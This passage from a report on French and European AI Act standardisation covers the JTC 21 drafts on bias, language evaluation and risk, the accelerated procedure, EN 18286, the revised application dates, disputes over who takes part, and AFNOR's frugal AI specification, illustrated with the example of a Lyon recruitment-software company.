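Trade associations stated their positions more sharply. AFNUM, which represents makers of consumer electronics and network equipment, published *Intelligence Artificielle* in April 2021, when the Commission's proposal was imminent. The paper presented AI as a gradual improvement to products such as televisions, and argued that existing safety and liability law could handle it. It favoured voluntary international standards and rules for each sector, and opposed any conformity assessment that duplicated an existing one. It argued that an autonomous car, for instance, should go through vehicle approval without a second procedure for AI. This approach would give AFNUM's members fewer new duties, but the worry about double checks was reasonable, and participants in the later workshops shared it.

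AFNUM also wanted the level of explanation to match the use, with more detail when AI helps a doctor decide than when it manages a warehouse. JTC 21 could accommodate this, because Bezombes treated explainability as a concept common to all sectors and the level of explanation as dependent on the context.

The metalworking employers' federation, UIMM, represented companies that buy and operate machines. In *Que peut-on attendre de la normalisation en matière d'intelligence artificielle ?*, Gambelli, its director for health and safety, accepted that AI specialists should write standards for the core of an AI system, but argued that standards for its industrial uses needed people who knew machines and accidents. Gambelli called AI a catch-all concept and asked for safety classes based on how predictable a system must be. A press that uses a camera to sort finished parts could then face less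 strict requirements than one that uses a camera to control when the press closes.

Gambelli also objected that the draft Act contained no principle of risk analysis. This was wrong as stated, because the proposal required a risk management system and the Commission listed risk management first in its request. The objection makes more sense as a criticism of the Act's other requirements, which apply to every high-risk system regardless of what that system's risk analysis finds.

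UIMM and the workshop organisers disagreed about the role of users. Hub France IA rated users' knowledge of standards as nil and saw little need to train them, since they come at the end of the supply chain. Gambelli thought users should take part precisely because they come last. The employer faces liability first when a machine injures someone, and its operators know things about the work that nobody has written down. He acknowledged that most users, including large companies, would find it hard to organise themselves to take part.

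His first recommendation was that standards bodies should not use AI to artificially stimulate the market for certification and training, both of which AFNOR's group sells. The April 2025 AFNOR presentation in which Fauroux explained the state's mandate and the six axes also listed the advantages of ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

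## French work on the AI Act standards, 2024 to 2026

When the AI Act came into force in August 2024, none of the standards the Commission had requested was ready. French delegates were leading several of the groups and drafts involved. Hub France IA noted that year that France was running projects at the European level, partly in response to the Commission's request.

### French posts and drafts in JTC 21

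The table lists the French-led work. Its information on progress comes from ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which covers JTC 21 for groups with little time to attend, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Luxembourg's public quality portal. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Group or draft | Subject | Latest known state |
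|---|---|---|
| Working group 1, Strategic Advisory Group | Planning, and consistency between drafts | Guide to the whole set of standards still a draft in July 2026 |
| Working group 4 | Foundations, ethics and society | Standard on the skills of AI ethicists out in 2026; trustworthiness framework still a draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language systems | Committee consultation until 12 December 2025; draft in July 2026 |
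| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision | Working draft consultation until 17 December 2025; draft in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical tests of neural-network robustness | International vote open in December 2025 |

StandICT.eu's *CEN/CENELEC JTC 21 Artificial Intelligence WG1 Strategic Advisory Group* lists Patrick Bezombes, the first known chair of the French AI committee, as convenor (chair) of the strategy group. Its *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* lists him as convenor for the bias draft. Neither listing is dated, so he may have handed over one of the posts since. Arnault Ioualalen, SC 42's first French editor, was still editing the robustness text in October 2024.

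In 2021 Bezombes asked how anyone could specify and assess fairness, and the bias draft has to provide part of the answer. It covers bias in any data used to build or test a system and in the design of the algorithm. It includes bias that the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". That wording could leave a gap. If the Lyon company specifies that its software should favour unbroken careers, a low rank for someone who took parental leave follows the specification, even though the rule may disadvantage women. But the scope also refers to the AI Act, which requires providers to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, so the drafters have grounds to cover such a case.

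Testing for bias often requires sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data in exceptional cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, extended this permission to deployers. An employer using the Lyon software may now use sensitive data to test for bias itself if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must protect the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

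The two European projects France promoted in 2022 have had mixed success. One, the common description of trustworthy AI, appears to have become prEN 18229, a framework central to the Commission's request. According to ETUC, it had two parts in December 2025, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. Portail Qualité lists three parts, one each on logging, transparency and human oversight, so JTC 21 may have divided the text again.

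The catalogue of AI risks has been less successful. JTC 21 set aside early contributions to a catalogue to finish the risk management standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. The July 2026 list includes a checklist of AI risks, but as a technical report, which sets no requirements. If this is the French project, it is no longer a candidate for harmonisation and cannot give a presumption of conformity.

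### Evaluating a language system

France first proposed the language-evaluation standard for Europe, but it is now a joint project of the European committee JTC 21 and the international committee SC 42. Developers could use the same methods inside and outside the EU, but countries with no vote at CEN can also shape the text.

The draft describes how to measure the quality of a language system's results to judge whether the system suits its function. It covers numerical metrics and other methods, and explains how to choose, apply and interpret them. A companion document, ISO/IEC 23281, describes the tasks these systems perform, because developers use different names for the same task and some tasks are harder in certain languages.

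Suppose the Lyon software has to find diplomas in CVs. The company prepares a test set in which people have marked 1,000 diplomas. The software reports 900, of which 810 are correct. Two common metrics describe this result:

- Precision is the share of reported diplomas that are correct: 810 out of 900, or 90%.
- Recall is the share of real diplomas that the software found: 810 out of 1,000, or 81%.

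A company that published only the precision would hide the 190 diplomas its software missed. The overall recall can also mislead. If 100 of the diplomas are foreign and the software finds 30 of those, its recall is 30% for foreign diplomas and about 87% for French ones. An evaluator has to decide in advance to separate the two groups, so guidance on choosing and interpreting metrics matters as much as the formulas.

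The draft's stated scope includes no minimum score. A company could therefore follow the method correctly and get a poor result, and someone would still have to judge whether 30% is acceptable for recruitment. The vision draft has almost the same scope, applied to images.

This work addresses accuracy, a weak point in the French roadmap of 2022. It also fits the Commission's broad definition of accuracy, since finding a diploma and translating a letter require different tests.

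### Why the standards are late

The Commission's 2023 request had set a deadline of April 2025. At a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC. The state of the drafts partly supports this explanation. The group working on datasets was still asking for contributions, and AFNOR was preparing EU-funded training for current and future JTC 21 members and had sent out a questionnaire on the obstacles they faced.

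Disagreements and legal shortcomings also slowed the work. The risk management group was reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions and had not yet decided which entities its standard applied to. The Commission found that the cybersecurity draft did not meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, so its drafters had to rewrite it extensively. More experts would help with such problems, but they would also submit more comments to resolve. The original timetable of less than two years was optimistic in any case.

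The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures on 14–16 October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the new procedure:

1. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 finishes six of the most delayed drafts.
2. The working groups receive each draft for information and final comments.
3. National bodies hold a public enquiry.
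4. If the result is positive, CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and publish the standard. They deal with the enquiry comments in the next version.

The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. That timetable reduces the role of AFNOR's French committee in the six drafts, because the drafting has moved to a group that most French experts cannot join. If the Lyon company spots a faulty test during the enquiry and most countries approve the draft anyway, the test stays in the first edition. That edition could already give a presumption of conformity while JTC 21 works on the correction.

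### The first standard and the remaining drafts

JTC 21's first standard in support of the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. It covers quality management, one of the Commission's ten subjects. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and the decision took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Lyon company can now use the standard to gain a presumption of conformity, but only for its quality management system.

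In the French roadmap, AFNOR had hoped that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, would become a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC started the procedure to adopt it in Europe, but ETUC reports that it does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements. This is likely partly because organisations can set their own objectives and exclude measures from the standard's list if they justify the choice, as Nathalie Bonnin of AFNOR's Marseille office explained in an April 2025 presentation with her colleague Fauroux. A provider cannot opt out of a legal requirement in this way. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may still reassure customers, but it does not bring the legal benefit that AFNOR had hoped for.

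The other main drafts are at different stages. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national members for enquiry in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows a Slovenian edition of the cybersecurity draft dated 1 July, which suggests that its enquiry had also started.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Citation in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
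| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry from May 2026 |
| prEN 18229 | Trustworthiness framework | Enquiries planned for early 2026; draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Slovenian edition of the draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Draft in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned for February 2026; draft in July 2026 |
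| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | International enquiry until February 2026; draft in July 2026 |

### New dates for the AI Act

Most obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make their start depend on the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software;
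- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

The European Union cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change. The Lyon company gains 16 months, but the obligations will apply on the new date even if the bias and data standards are still missing. The obligations will not apply to a version already on the market by then until the company significantly changes its design, so some companies may have little immediate use for the standards.

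The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. French metalworking employers had wanted something close to this when they argued that writing standards for industrial AI required people who knew machines. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those cited for the AI Act, so JTC 21's work still matters to them.

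For other regulated products, the amendment calls on the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act with the law for each product. AFNOR's sector committees could therefore have AI work to do long after JTC 21 finishes its first set of standards.

### Who writes the standards

Moving the late drafts to a small group reduced participation in a process whose membership was already disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU policy, searched online for people working in JTC 21 and found 143. By its count, 55% of them came from companies or consultancies.

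JTC 21 does not publish a membership list, so an online search was a reasonable method, but it favours people who advertise their committee work, which consultants have a commercial reason to do. The search probably missed many others, since about 200 people registered for the Copenhagen meeting alone. It is also hard to tell from an expert's employer whose interests the expert defends. Bezombes, for example, was a consultant in 2019, but he advised the French administration and had an EU grant. The count is good evidence of a strong business presence, but weaker evidence of its exact size or its influence on the texts.

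The Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. It wanted the European Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and open the minutes to the public. In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process closely. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The Commission also described standardization as a private, market-driven activity and said it had no power over technical content that met the legal requirements.

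CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months on how they have balanced participation. But in August 2025 the responsible Commission department told the Observatory that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Without them, it is hard to see how officials could check the reports.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied either. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked what legal means the Commission had to require more openness. She pointed out that the 2024 court ruling on access to harmonised standards dealt with finished texts, and left open whether the public should also see minutes and lists of participants.

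Little is public about the French delegation. Its known experts include Bezombes, Ioualalen and Marion Ho-Dac, a professor of private law at the Université d'Artois who sits on the French AI committee. SaferAI, a non-profit based in France, attended the Copenhagen meeting as part of a national delegation, probably the French one. The French side is therefore not made up only of large companies, but too few members are known to calculate a French equivalent of the Observatory's 55%.

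Lawyers matter in this work because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l’intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, calls the Act a key text for citizens as much as for industry. An engineer can measure how often the Lyon software finds foreign diplomas (30%) and French ones (87%), but deciding whether the gap is unlawful discrimination takes legal judgement. JTC 21 is preparing only a technical report on assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights, so any requirements on the subject will have to come from other standards, such as those on risk and bias.

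### Frugal AI

Some French work fell outside the Commission's request. In June 2024 AFNOR published Spec 2314, a general framework for frugal AI. A volunteer group writes an AFNOR Spec quickly, without the full consensus procedure of a standard. The ecology ministry took part in this one. Juliette Fropier, the head of AI at the ministry's Ecolab, appears beside the document in Fauroux's presentation, which misprints its number as 2310.

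Under Spec 2314, an AI service is frugal if it meets three conditions:

- Its promoters have shown that they need AI, because no less resource-intensive solution would achieve the same aim.
- The producer, supplier and customer follow good practices to reduce its environmental impact.
- They have questioned the need and the intended use beforehand, with the aim of staying within planetary limits.

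Frugality is thus a stricter requirement than efficiency. An employer that receives 15 applications a year could simply read them, so using the Lyon software would not be frugal even if it consumed very little electricity.

The method for measuring impact covers the equipment's whole life cycle, from manufacture to use and disposal, and includes users' devices, networks and data centres. A company that counted only the electricity used to train its model would miss the metals in the chips, as well as the computers that customers replace to run the software. However, a small supplier depends on figures from chip makers and cloud companies, which may not provide them.

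A European project followed, which ETUC listed in December 2025 as guidelines and metrics for the environmental impact of AI. By July 2026 it had become prEN 18287, and its title included "requirements and guidance", so JTC 21 may be planning something firmer than advice. Environmental impact is not among the Commission's ten subjects, and following this standard would not help a company show that it complies with the Act's high-risk requirements. The French interest in frugality therefore comes more from environmental policy than from the AI Act.

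### AI in the 2025–2030 strategy

The *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* describes AI as one of the major fields in which France leads standards work. Two of its aims are too broad to check in 2030. One is to strengthen European partnerships to maintain French influence in AI and other technologies. The other is for France to anticipate new uses of AI and set limits on them to prevent social or ethical abuses.

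The speed target is easier to check. By 2030, France wants to be able to produce a strategic standard in less than twelve months while keeping the process inclusive. CEN and CENELEC have allowed it to test a proposal for *normes éclair*, or "lightning standards". By comparison, EN 18286 appeared more than three years after the Commission's first request.

Faster work will need experts who can give it more time, and the strategy warns that many current experts are close to retirement. It proposes that companies treat standards work as part of an expert's career, and says the state will support investment in it, notably through the research tax credit. AFNOR puts the average effort at one day a month. At that rate, the engineer from Lyon would have fewer than twelve working days to learn the procedure, read the drafts and persuade the other members.
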